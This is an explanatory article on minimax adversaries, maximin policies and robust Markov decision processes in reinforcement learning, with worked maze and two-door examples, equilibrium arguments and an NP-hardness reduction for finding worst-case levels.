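# Minimax adversaries and maximin policies in reinforcement learning

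## Levels, policies and worst-case return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Agents often train in simulated environments, and an agent that has mastered one simulated maze may fail when the walls move. One remedy is to train the agent against a minimax adversary, a procedure that takes the agent's current policy, or way of behaving, and returns the version of the environment in which that policy earns the least reward. A maximin policy is one whose lowest reward, across all the versions the adversary can choose, is as high as possible.

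### A maze as a decision process

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing inventories over time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a probability for each starting state, and transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

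In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents in mazes on a 15 by 15 grid. A border of walls leaves 169 free tiles, which hold the agent's starting point, the goal and up to 50 wall blocks. Within one maze, the state is the agent's tile and the direction it faces. The agent can turn or move forward by one tile, but it stays in place if a wall blocks its way. If it reaches the goal on step M of an episode with a limit of T steps, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, which is higher for quicker routes.

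A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives each action a probability. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards,

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Dennis and colleagues set γ to 0.995. With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that always finds the goal on step 50 collects a reward of 0.82, and discounting brings its return down to about 0.64. Grand-Clément mentions another reading of γ, which goes back to the first work on MDPs: 1 − γ is the probability that the process stops at any given step and pays nothing afterwards. At 0.995 that is one chance in 200 per step.

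In an MDP the agent knows the state, but in the mazes of Dennis and colleagues it receives only a 5 by 5 window of tiles and the direction it faces. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models this by adding a set of observations and an observation function, which maps the state to what the agent receives. Because two corridors can look identical through a small window, a single observation may not be enough to determine the agent's position. Dennis and colleagues therefore used recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps.

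### From one environment to a family

A POMDP describes a single maze. Dennis and colleagues introduced the underspecified POMDP to describe all the mazes that a designer might build on the same grid. It adds a set Θ of free parameters that enter the transition function. Choosing a value θ from Θ yields an ordinary POMDP. In the maze, θ lists the positions of the starting point, the goal and the walls. It could also describe the track in a car-racing simulator, as in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), or the size of a grid, as in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025).

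A level θ is one complete setting, and Θ is the set of levels. The return of policy π on level θ is U_θ(π).

Papers differ on how much of the environment θ may control. *TRACED* (2025) lets θ set the starting state and the transitions, while all levels share the same reward function and observation function. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change the rewards, transitions and observations. Moving a wall changes the transitions and what the agent observes through its window, and moving the goal changes where the reward falls. So if all levels share one reward function and one observation function, the state must include the positions of the walls and the goal.

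Level sets grow very quickly. On 169 free tiles, a starting point, a goal and exactly 50 wall blocks can be arranged into more than 10⁴⁷ different mazes. *PACE* (2026) notes that because Θ can be large or even continuous, training on every level is infeasible, so the agent encounters only a small subset.

Unless stated otherwise, a level stays fixed throughout an episode. The agent does not receive θ as an input and can learn about the level only through what it observes. *TRACED* uses the same convention, with a policy that takes the observations and actions so far as input.

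Some papers let θ change at every step. The original definition by Dennis and colleagues allows this, and they used it in an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary added a torque to each joint at each time step. The adversary chose the torques without access to the robot's state, so one can still treat the whole sequence of torques as a single level with many parameters. One cannot do this when the adversary reacts to what happens during the episode.

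### What a policy may remember

A stationary policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far in the episode. In an ordinary MDP with known transition probabilities and finitely many states and actions, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, but this is not guaranteed when the level is unknown.

Grand-Clément shows why with a three-state example. From a starting room, one door leads to a good room with reward 1 and the other to a bad room with reward 0, and the agent returns to the starting room after either. The two levels differ only in which door leads where. The best return a stationary policy can guarantee is γ/(2(1 − γ²)), which the agent gets on both levels by tossing a fair coin to choose a door at every visit. With a history-dependent policy, the agent can toss the coin only on the first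 visit, then keep using that door if it led to the good room and the other door if it didn't. This gives a return of γ(1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²)) on both levels. With γ = 0.9, the return is about 2.37 for the stationary policy and 4.29 for the history-dependent policy, compared with 4.74 for an agent that knew the level from the start.

The gain depends on the level staying fixed. If the adversary may swap the doors before every choice, the outcome of the first visit carries no information about the next one, and Grand-Clément shows that tossing a coin at every visit is then optimal. This extra freedom for the adversary can only lower the guarantee, but it can also make the mathematics easier, which is part of its appeal. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) lets the adversary choose new parameter values at each step and acknowledges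 that this is conservative for its vehicle example. It notes that fixed but unknown values would lead to a partially observable model that is drastically more complex to solve.

In a policy mixture, the agent draws one policy at random from a list at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, as in the method of Sygkounas and colleagues. This differs from averaging the policies' action probabilities at each step. Suppose that an agent can reach the goal by turning left twice or right twice, and that one turn each way, in either order, ends in a trap. An even mixture of "always left" and "always right" reaches the goal every time, while a stationary policy that turns left or right with equal probability at each junction falls into the trap half the time.

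Mixtures cannot earn more than history-dependent policies. By Kuhn's theorem, a result from game theory, an agent that remembers its own history can reproduce the behaviour of any mixture by choosing suitable action probabilities after each history. Mixtures can earn more than stationary policies, and more than any single policy from a short list.

### Worst case and average

The worst-case return of a policy is the smallest return it earns on any level in the level set:

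min over θ in Θ of U_θ(π).

The average return instead weights the levels by a probability distribution. Domain randomisation, a common training method, trains for the average by drawing levels from a fixed distribution, usually the uniform one. Dennis and colleagues trace uniform weighting to decision theory's principle of insufficient reason, which they credit to Laplace, and the worst-case criterion to its maximin principle, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the mid-twentieth century.

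The two criteria can recommend different policies. The returns in this table are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Open room | Corridor | Winding maze | Average return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run straight ahead, turn only at walls | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.1 |
| Follow the left-hand wall | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.4** |
| Turn at random | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

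Running straight ahead has the best average return because of the two easy levels, but following the wall has the best worst-case return. The worst level depends on the policy. The agent that runs straight ahead does worst in the winding maze, while the agent that follows the wall does worst in the open room, because it circles the edge and takes a long time to reach a goal in the middle. A minimax adversary therefore needs access to the policy to choose the worst level.

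In this table, putting most of the weight on the winding maze would make the two criteria agree, because wall-following would then be the best policy on average as well. An example by Dennis and colleagues shows that such weights may not exist when the agent must pick a single policy rather than randomize over several. The example has five levels and six policies. One policy, the steady one, earns 75 on every level. Each of the other five earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, and the level where it earns 0 is different for each policy. Whatever the weights, the average returns of these five policies have a mean of 80, so at least one of them beats the steady policy on average. The steady policy is still the best by the worst-case criterion, because its lowest return is 75 and the lowest return of each of the others is 0.

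The steady policy is the maximin choice only if the agent cannot choose among policies at random. An agent that picks one of the five uneven policies uniformly at random has an expected return of 80 on every level, since four of the five earn 100 there. Its worst-case return is therefore 80, which is higher than the steady policy's. Whether a policy is maximin thus depends on the class of policies considered, which needs to be stated. The expected return of 80 also doesn't show that one episode in five earns nothing, which may be unacceptable where a single failure does serious harm.

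Calculating average return requires a distribution over levels, which a designer may have no good grounds to choose, while calculating worst-case return requires only the set of levels. However, worst-case return is very sensitive to that set, because adding a single level can lower it, no matter how rarely that level would occur in practice.

### The same problem with transition probabilities

Operations researchers have studied this problem since the mid-2000s in another vocabulary. Their starting point is an MDP whose transition probabilities come from data. A finite dataset yields an estimate and a margin of error, and a policy that is optimal for the estimate may do badly for other values within the margin. A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains all the transition probabilities that remain plausible, and asks for the policy with the best return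 against the worst member of the set. In the notation of Grand-Clément, R(π, P) is the return of policy π under transition probabilities P, and the problem is to find

sup over π of inf over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

where "sup" and "inf" are the maximum and minimum in a form that also covers infinite sets. The adversary, or "Nature", selects P once, before the first step. This matches the convention of a level that stays fixed for an episode, and the terms correspond one to one.

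| Levels | Robust MDP |
|---|---|
| Level θ | Transition probabilities P |
| Level set Θ | Uncertainty set 𝒫 |
| Return U_θ(π) | Return R(π, P) |
| Worst-case return of π | Infimum of R(π, P) over 𝒫 |
| Maximin policy | Optimal policy of the robust MDP |

In the maze, each arrangement of walls determines one table of transition probabilities, and the uncertainty set is the collection of these tables. The match is exact when the agent observes the full state and the levels differ only in their transitions. The problem is more general if the agent sees the maze only through a small window, or if the rewards also vary.

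### The meaning of NP-hard

Sygkounas and colleagues call the exact computation of a maximin policy intractable. The usual way to make such a claim precise is to prove that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An example is deciding whether a road map allows a round trip that passes through every town exactly once. Checking a proposed trip is quick, but nobody knows a method for finding one that stays quick on all large maps. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore solve all of NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. NP-hardness concerns the hardest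 instances as problems grow, so particular families of instances may still be easy, and approximations may still work well in practice.

A robust MDP is a special case of the problem with levels, so a proof that robust MDPs are NP-hard also applies to the general problem. A particular family of mazes could still be an easy case. Algorithms are harder to transfer because a method that relies on knowing the full state may not work for an agent with a limited view.

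## How the adversary picks a level and how the policy should answer

A minimax adversary answers a policy with the level on which that policy earns its worst-case return:

Λ(π) = argmin over θ in Θ of U_θ(π).

"Argmin" means the place where a minimum occurs, as opposed to its size. A maximin policy has the highest worst-case return in the class Π of policies under consideration:

π* = argmax over π in Π of min over θ in Θ of U_θ(π).

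Sygkounas and colleagues use these two formulas and describe the adversary as a point distribution, which puts all its probability on one level. This fits a broader framework by Dennis and colleagues, in which an adversary can be any rule that assigns each policy a distribution over levels. Domain randomisation assigns every policy the uniform distribution, while the minimax adversary assigns a point distribution that depends on the policy.

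Every such rule also ranks policies by their expected return on the levels it assigns to them. With the minimax adversary, this is the worst-case return, so the maximin policy ranks highest. Finding that policy requires letting the level change with the policy. It is easier to hold the level Λ(π) fixed and find the policy with the highest return on it, but that policy can do badly on every other level.

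When the level set is infinite, a worst level may not exist. Suppose a door opens with probability p at each attempt, where p can be any probability above 0. An agent that keeps trying the door earns less as p shrinks, but no value of p gives the lowest return. Adding p = 0, where the door never opens, creates a worst level. Grand-Clément proves that every policy has a worst case if the uncertainty set is compact, which for transition probabilities means that the set includes its limit points. With finitely many states and actions, an optimal history-dependent policy exists even without this condition.

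### Why one game has two names

"Minimax" comes from a tradition that counts losses, while reinforcement learning counts rewards. If the loss of a policy on a level is −U_θ(π), then

min over π of max over θ of −U_θ(π) = −( max over π of min over θ of U_θ(π) ),

and the same policy solves both problems. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes the two formulations in this way: in the minimax version the decision maker minimises and an antagonistic Nature maximises.

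Abraham Wald, who proposed the maximin principle, worked with losses. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper treated estimation and hypothesis testing as special cases of a single decision problem. The paper defined the risk of a decision rule as its expected loss given the unknown state of the world, and it also defined minimax decision rules. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) distinguished "Bayes solutions", which minimise some average risk, from "minimax solutions", which minimise the maximum risk. These correspond to training for the average return and the worst-case return, respectively.

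Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND Corporation memorandum, compared several criteria for such decisions by studying the axioms behind them. In a game against nature, the opponent is the unknown state of the world, which has no interests of its own. Dennis and colleagues take their terminology from Milnor, which is why they call the training technique a minimax adversary but the matching decision rule maximin.

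"Minimax" can also describe a distribution over levels. *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014) calls this distribution the minimax prior, and the policy on the other side of the game the maximin policy. The minimax prior makes the best achievable average return as low as possible, whereas a minimax adversary minimises the return of one given policy.

### One level is enough against a fixed policy

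An adversary that knows the policy gains nothing by spreading its choice over several levels. Let β be a distribution that gives level θ the weight β(θ), and let m be the worst-case return of the policy π. The average return of π under β is

U(π, β) = Σ β(θ) U_θ(π) ≥ Σ β(θ) m = m.

The inequality holds because every U_θ(π) is at least m and no weight is negative. The last step holds because the weights sum to 1. A point distribution on a worst level achieves m, so no distribution gives a lower value than that single level. The same argument works for an infinite level set, with an integral in place of the sum.

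In the earlier table of invented returns, the wall-following agent averages a return of 0.45 when the adversary splits its weight evenly between the open room and the winding maze, but 0.4 when the adversary always picks the open room.

*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about an agent that faces an unknown MDP. When nature moves second, it can pick the worst MDP for the policy. The proof assumes that nature can put all its weight on any single MDP. If the adversary had to give each of the three levels in the table a weight of at least 0.1, the lowest expected value it could force on wall-following would be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.43.

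The argument also applies to policies that randomise, provided the adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. In the earlier example with five uneven policies, an adversary that learned which policy the agent had drawn could choose the level where that policy earns 0, and the guarantee would fall from 80 to 0.

### Ties

If two or more levels share the lowest return, the argmin is a set, and the adversary needs a rule for choosing from it. The inequality above becomes an equality exactly when β puts all its weight on levels with return m, so any mixture of the tied levels is as damaging as any one of them.

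Ties are common because an agent's return doesn't depend on places it never reaches. For example, if an agent never enters the east wing of a maze, all levels that differ only in that wing give it the same return. Grand-Clément constructs a small robust MDP in which every member of the uncertainty set gives a certain policy the same return, even though the members differ in the return the agent would get from a state it never reaches.

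The choice among tied levels does not affect the current policy's worst-case return, but it can affect training. For example, one tied level may have a shortcut through the east wing where another has a dead end, and the next policy will depend on which one the adversary returned.

### Two levels and six policies

Grand-Clément's two-door example also shows what happens when the policy and the level respond to each other. The good room is behind the left door on the left level and behind the right door on the right level.

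An agent that always picks the good door collects a reward on every second step, which is worth γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that gets only the first choice wrong loses the first term and earns γ³/(1 − γ²), or about 3.84.

| Policy | Left level | Right level | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
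| Toss a coin at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Left first, then correct | 4.74 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Right first, then correct | 3.84 | 4.74 | 3.84 |
| Toss a coin first, then correct | 4.29 | 4.29 | **4.29** |

"Correct" means that the agent switches doors for good if the first one led to the bad room.

A stationary policy is defined by a single number x, the probability of taking the left door. It earns 4.74x on the left level and 4.74(1 − x) on the right level. The smaller of the two is largest at x = 1/2, so the most a stationary policy can guarantee is 2.37.

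No policy can guarantee more than 4.29. Before the first visit the agent has no information about the level, so it takes the left door with the same probability x on both levels. Its chance of a reward on that visit is x on one level and 1 − x on the other, and one of these is at most 1/2. On that level the first visit contributes at most γ/2 = 0.45. Later visits contribute at most 3.84, for a total of at most 4.29. Choosing the first door by a coin toss and then correcting achieves this bound, so it is a maximin policy among all history-dependent policies.

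A deterministic policy has to commit to a first door, and the adversary can make that door the wrong one, so the best guarantee without randomisation is 3.84. Choosing the first door by coin toss adds the remaining 0.45.

### Best responses that never settle

A player's best response is the optimal choice when the other player's choice is fixed. A natural way to look for a maximin policy is to alternate best responses. The adversary finds the worst level for the current policy, the agent learns the best policy for that level, and the two steps repeat.

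Suppose the agent begins with "always left". The adversary picks the right level, where this policy earns 0. The agent switches to "always right" and earns 4.74. The adversary then picks the left level, the return drops to 0 again, and the agent goes back to "always left". This two-round cycle repeats forever, and every policy in it has a worst-case return of 0.

The cycle depends partly on ties. On the left level, "left first, then correct" also earns 4.74, because the first choice succeeds. If the agent always happened to choose this kind of best response, the return would alternate between 4.74 and 3.84. Every policy in that cycle guarantees 3.84 rather than 0, but the process still does not stop or reach 4.29. Choosing a best response to one level does not favour the version that can correct itself, since both versions behave identically on that level.

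Starting from the maximin policy does not help. Under that policy, the agent tosses a coin first and then corrects, so the two levels tie and the adversary picks one of them, say the left level. The maximin policy earns 4.29 there, while "always left" earns 4.74, so the best response is to switch to "always left", which has a worst-case return of 0.

This game has no equilibrium in which the adversary always picks the same level. In an equilibrium, each side's choice is a best response to the other's. Any best response to the left level always takes the left door on the first visit. That choice is wrong on the right level, where the policy then earns at most 3.84, compared with 4.74 on the left level, so the adversary does better by switching. The same reasoning rules out the right level. Agents that learn by small gradient steps instead of full best responses can also cycle in this way.

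### The order of play

In the maximin problem the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks a level with full knowledge of that policy. In the reverse order, the adversary commits to a level and the agent answers with the best policy for it. The second order is never worse for the agent:

max over π of min over θ of U_θ(π) ≤ min over θ of max over π of U_θ(π).

To prove this, take any policy π and any level θ. The worst-case return of π is at most U_θ(π), which is at most the best return any policy can get on θ. This holds for every pair, including the policy with the highest worst-case return and the level with the lowest best return.

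In the two-door game, the left side is 4.29. The right side is 4.74, because an agent that knows the level always picks the good door. The difference of 0.45 is the value of knowing the level before the first choice.

The adversary can eliminate this advantage by committing to a distribution instead of a level. Suppose that it announces a probability q for the left level and then draws the level in secret. The agent's best response is to try the likelier door first and then correct, which earns an average of

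0.9 × max(q, 1 − q) + 3.84.

This is 4.74 at q = 1 and 4.56 at q = 0.8, and it reaches its minimum of 4.29 at q = 1/2. The agent can guarantee exactly 4.29 when it commits first, so the order of play no longer matters when the adversary uses even weights.

The adversary must mix levels at equilibrium, even though one level is enough against a fixed policy. If the agent tosses a coin to choose its first door and then corrects, the left level, the right level and every mixture of them give the same return, 4.29. But unless the mixture is even, the agent can get a higher return by going to the likelier door first. The coin toss is a best response only to the even mixture, which gives the agent no reason to prefer either door on its first visit.

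### When the two orders give the same value

The equality in the two-door game is a case of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem applies to zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if each player has finitely many options and may choose among them at random. In every such game, the highest expected payoff that the maximising player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the minimising player can limit them. This payoff is called the value of the game.

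Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to reinforcement learning. They assume finitely many MDPs, states and actions, a known reward function and an episode of fixed length. Under these conditions

max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β),

where π ranges over all history-dependent policies and β over all distributions on the MDPs.

Their proof turns the problem into a table. With finitely many histories, there are only finitely many deterministic history-dependent policies. Each of them gets a row, each MDP gets a column, and each entry is the return of that policy in that MDP. A randomised policy corresponds to a set of weights σ on the rows, for the reason that makes mixtures and history-dependent policies equally powerful. The average return is then

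U(π, β) = Σ σ(d) β(μ) U(d, μ),

with the sum running over all rows d and all columns μ. For fixed β this is linear in σ, and for fixed σ it is linear in β, which is the form that von Neumann's theorem requires.

The table can be very large. For three visits to the starting room, a deterministic policy must choose a door for the first visit, one for each of the two possible outcomes before the second, and one for each of the four possible sequences of outcomes before the third. That is seven choices between two doors, which makes 2⁷ = 128 policies, and a fourth visit raises the number to 32,768. So although the theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, it doesn't give a practical way to compute it.

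The proof also shows how the result can fail for a smaller class of policies. If the agent may use only deterministic policies, the best return it can guarantee in the two-door game is 3.84, but an adversary that commits to a distribution first cannot hold the agent's return below 4.29. If the agent may use only stationary policies, its return may not be linear in its action probabilities. In the earlier example where the agent must turn the same way twice, an agent that turns left with probability x each time succeeds with probability x² + (1 − x)², and the theorem does not apply to this function.

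When the two orders do give the same value V, the equilibrium follows directly. Let π* be a maximin policy and β* a minimax prior. Then

V = min over β of U(π*, β) ≤ U(π*, β*) ≤ max over π of U(π, β*) = V,

so all the terms are equal, and π* and β* are best responses to each other. Grand-Clément gives this argument for stationary policies and single members of an uncertainty set, and also proves the converse, that a pair of mutual best responses makes the two orders equal. One consequence is that equilibrium choices are interchangeable: any maximin policy forms an equilibrium with any minimax prior.

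An agent can train perfectly on the adversary's equilibrium distribution and still learn a policy that falls short of maximin. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that for any fixed distribution over MDPs, some deterministic history-dependent policy is optimal, but that this policy is only a best response, not a solution to the maximin problem. In the two-door game, "left first, then correct" earns an average of 4.29 against the even mixture, as much as any policy can, but guarantees only 3.84.

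### Uneven weights

The mixture in the two-door game is even because the doors are symmetric. The equilibrium distribution is usually uneven, as in the earlier table of three policies and three levels. If the agent may draw one of those three policies at random, the maximin mixture runs straight ahead with probability 1/9 and follows the wall with probability 8/9. Its expected return is 0.456 in the open room, 0.622 in the corridor and 0.456 in the winding maze, so it guarantees 0.456, compared with 0.4 for wall-following alone.

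The adversary gives a weight of 4/9 to the open room, 5/9 to the winding maze and nothing to the corridor. Against this distribution, running straight ahead and following the wall both earn 0.456, and turning at random earns 0.389. The agent cannot earn more than 0.456 and the adversary cannot make it earn less, so the two mixtures form an equilibrium.

The best policy under uniform weights guarantees only 0.1. Similarly, in experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the worst-case distribution varied between settings, and policies trained for it were more robust than those trained for a uniform distribution.

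### Levels with chance built in

The adversary's equilibrium strategy can be a single level if the level set contains suitable intermediate cases. Suppose the two-door game has a level for every p from 0 to 1. On level p, the left door leads to the good room with probability p at each visit, and the right door leads there with probability 1 − p. The original levels are p = 1 and p = 0.

On the level p = 1/2, the agent has an even chance at every visit whichever door it picks, so every policy earns 2.37. Therefore no policy can guarantee more than 2.37 on the enlarged level set, and choosing a door by coin toss at every visit guarantees exactly 2.37. The level p = 1/2 and the coin-tossing policy are best responses to each other, and the adversary does not need to mix levels.

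The level p = 1/2 differs from an even mixture of the two original levels. In the mixture, a single random draw before the episode decides which door is good, so the agent can find out from its first visit. At p = 1/2, each visit has a new draw, so past outcomes carry no information. Adding the intermediate levels therefore lowers the guarantee of the best history-dependent policy from 4.29 to 2.37. The guarantee of the best stationary policy stays at 2.37.

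Grand-Clément proves for robust MDPs in general that the value is the same whichever player moves first, provided the uncertainty set is compact and convex and the adversary's choice at one state does not restrict its choice at another. This holds with the adversary choosing a single member of the set and the agent choosing a stationary policy. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. A finite collection of mazes is not convex, because a tile either has a wall or does not, and no maze in the collection lies halfway between the two.

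## Why finding the worst level is hard

The formula for the minimax adversary defines a policy's worst level but doesn't provide a way to find it. The obvious method is to compute the policy's return on every level and choose the level with the lowest return, which works only when there are few levels.

In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, a fixed starting point and goal leave 167 free tiles. An adversary that must place exactly 25 walls can choose from about 3.6 × 10²⁹ mazes. A computer that evaluated a billion mazes per second would need 11 trillion years to evaluate them all.

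If the adversary may cut the agent off completely, it can skip the search and put four walls around the goal. Every policy then earns 0, unless the agent starts next to the goal. If the adversary must leave one shortest route clear, that route takes up at most 23 tiles, and more than 10²⁷ mazes are still possible.

### Linked choices

A large number of options does not by itself make a search hard. An empty maze with 169 tiles and four directions has 676 states, one for each combination of tile and direction. With three actions (turn left, turn right, move forward), there are more than 10³²² deterministic stationary policies. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can still find the best policy in polynomial time by dynamic programming. It computes the value of each state, which is the return from that state onwards, from the values of the states that can follow it. It then picks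 the best action in each state separately.

Grand-Clément asks why the adversary cannot do the same, since the policy and the transition probabilities enter the formula for the return in similar ways. The two are chosen from different kinds of sets. An agent can choose its action in each state independently, but an adversary's choices in different states are often linked. In a maze, one wall blocks entry from up to four neighbouring tiles, and with a budget of 25 walls, each one placed in a corridor leaves one fewer for the rest of the maze.

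### The Hamiltonian-cycle reduction

Links between states can make the inner problem NP-hard even when there are no decisions to make. Grand-Clément proves this with a reduction from *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, in which Goh, Bayati and colleagues studied the cost-effectiveness of screening for colorectal cancer.

The reduction starts from the earlier problem of finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The map is a directed graph with a set V of vertices (the towns) and a set E of edges (one-way roads). The round trip is a Hamiltonian cycle, and Richard Karp showed in 1972 that deciding whether a graph has one is NP-hard.

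Each vertex becomes a state with a single action. The agent starts at a vertex s₀ and earns a reward of 1 at every time step it spends there, including the first, and 0 anywhere else. A level is a table P of transition probabilities that meets three conditions:

- P(s, s′) is 0 unless the graph has an edge from s to s′.
- Each row sums to 1, because the agent must go somewhere.
- Each column sums to 1, so the probabilities of entering any given vertex also add up to 1.

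The column condition links the states, so the agent always returns to s₀ eventually and the adversary can only delay the return. Without this condition, the adversary could send the agent to two vertices joined by roads in both directions and keep it there forever.

Let τ be the number of steps until the agent first returns to s₀. Each later return takes an independent amount of time with the same distribution, so the expected discounted sum of rewards is

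R = 1 + E[γ^τ] + E[γ^τ]² + … = 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]).

The adversary wants E[γ^τ] to be as small as possible. By Jensen's inequality, E[γ^τ] is at least γ^E[τ], because γ^x is a convex function of x. The average return time E[τ] is at most |V|, the number of vertices. This follows from the column condition, under which the agent spends equal shares of its time, in the long run, at all the vertices it can reach from s₀. There are at most |V| of these, so it spends at least 1/|V| of its time at s₀. Together, the two facts give

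R ≥ 1/(1 − γ^|V|).

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, one of the levels sends the agent around it. The agent then returns to s₀ every |V| steps and earns 1 + γ^|V| + γ^(2|V|) + …, which equals the bound.

For the converse, suppose that some level P* reaches the bound, so both inequalities are equalities. Jensen's inequality is strict when τ varies, so τ must always equal |V|. P* may still contain random transitions, so it may not be a single cycle. But by a theorem of Birkhoff, any table whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of deterministic tables in which each vertex has one road in and one road out. Each deterministic table divides the vertices into separate cycles. If the cycle through s₀ in one of them were shorter than |V|, the agent would have some chance of following it under P* and returning in fewer than |V| steps, which contradicts τ = |V|. The cycle through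 s₀ therefore has length |V| and is Hamiltonian.

So the worst-case return is at most 1/(1 − γ^|V|) exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Building the states, rewards and conditions from the graph takes little time, so a fast algorithm for worst-case returns would also give a fast way to tell whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. Goh and colleagues also require the discount factor to be rational, since a computer could not otherwise make this comparison exactly.

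### Four vertices

The bound is easy to check on a graph with vertices A, B, C and D. The agent starts at A, and the discount factor is 0.9. Edges run both ways between A and B and between C and D, and one way from B to C and from D to A. The agent can go around all four vertices, or the adversary can divide them into two two-step cycles. The adversary can also average the two tables.

| Level | Steps until the agent is back at A | Average steps | Return |
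|---|---|---|---|
| Full cycle through A, B, C and D | Always 4 | 4 | **2.91** |
| Even average of the two tables | 2 half the time, otherwise 4 or more | 4 | 3.13 |
| A and B in one cycle, C and D in another | Always 2 | 2 | 5.26 |

The full cycle gives 1/(1 − 0.9⁴) = 2.91, which is the bound. If the roads from B to C and from D to A are missing, only the two-step cycles remain and the worst-case return is 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26. The even average illustrates Jensen's inequality. Its average return time is also four steps, but under discounting, coming back early raises the total more than coming back late lowers it.

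Finding the worst level is hard even when there are finitely many levels and transitions are deterministic. If the adversary may use only deterministic tables, the level set is finite, and the return on each level is 1/(1 − γ^ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the cycle through s₀. The lowest return still equals the bound exactly when a Hamiltonian cycle exists. The search is hard because a few short rules describe a set of levels too large to list, much as a wall budget does for mazes.

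### Approximate answers

An adversary may only need to find a level that is nearly the worst, but how much this helps depends on how close to the worst it has to be. With 100 vertices and a discount factor of 0.9, a full cycle gives a return of about 1.0000266 and a cycle of length 99 gives about 1.0000295, so an error of 0.00001 would hide the difference.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved a more general hardness theorem. They build the uncertainty set from past observations so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. They show that for uncertainty sets defined by finitely many linear constraints, deciding whether a stationary policy's worst-case return falls below a given value is strongly NP-hard in general. "Strongly" means that the problem stays NP-hard even if all the numbers in the input are small.

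In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) explain what this means for approximation. Let ε be the error that the adversary will accept. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and log(1/ε), which is proportional to the number of correct decimal places. They conclude that the best one can realistically hope for is a running time polynomial in 1/ε, where each further decimal place multiplies the running time by a constant factor of at least ten.

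The deterministic version of the graph problem shows that even approximating the answer to within ε can be hard if the discount factor may approach 1. With 100 vertices and a discount factor of 0.99, cycles of length 100 and 99 give returns of 1.577 and 1.587. If the discount factor is set to 1 − 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of vertices, this difference shrinks only in proportion to 1/|V|, so a method that ran in time polynomial in |V| and 1/ε could detect Hamiltonian cycles in polynomial time.

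Sets with linked transitions arise in practice. Li and colleagues point out that, for large samples, the smallest confidence regions around a standard estimate of the transition probabilities are ellipsoids, which generally link the transitions of different states. They propose two methods for such sets when the policy is fixed. The first adds random noise to gradient steps and finds the global worst case, but it is slow. The second is efficient and deterministic but only approximate, and its error bound grows with a measure of how strongly the set links its states.

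Simple local searches can stop before they find the worst level. Suppose two doors lead to the goal by equally short routes, and the agent uses whichever is open. Blocking both doors forces the agent into a long detour, but blocking only one leaves its return unchanged. A search that adds one wall at a time and keeps only changes that lower the return would reject blocking the first door, so it would never reach the level with both blocked.

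### The cost of estimating returns

The hardness results assume that the adversary knows the transition probabilities of each level. In reinforcement learning, the adversary often has only a simulator, so it estimates the policy's return on a level by averaging over many episodes.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of episodes that is always enough. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the average of n independent episodes misses the true value by t or more is at most

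2e^(−2nt²).

For an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, this requires n ≥ ln(40)/0.005, or 738 episodes. Halving the error to 0.025 quadruples the number to 2,952.

These figures are conservative because the inequality holds for any distribution of returns between 0 and 1. If each episode's return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is the most variable case, the usual normal approximation gives about 384 episodes instead of 738. When neither the policy nor the level involves chance, one episode is enough.

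The 738 episodes cover a single level. To be 95% confident that its return estimates for 1,000 levels are all within 0.05, the adversary can divide the 5% chance of failure equally among the levels. It then needs 2,120 episodes per level, or about 2.1 million in total. The total grows almost entirely because there are more levels to test, since the number of episodes per level grows only with the logarithm of the number of levels and would be about 14,000 even for all 3.6 × 10²⁹ mazes.

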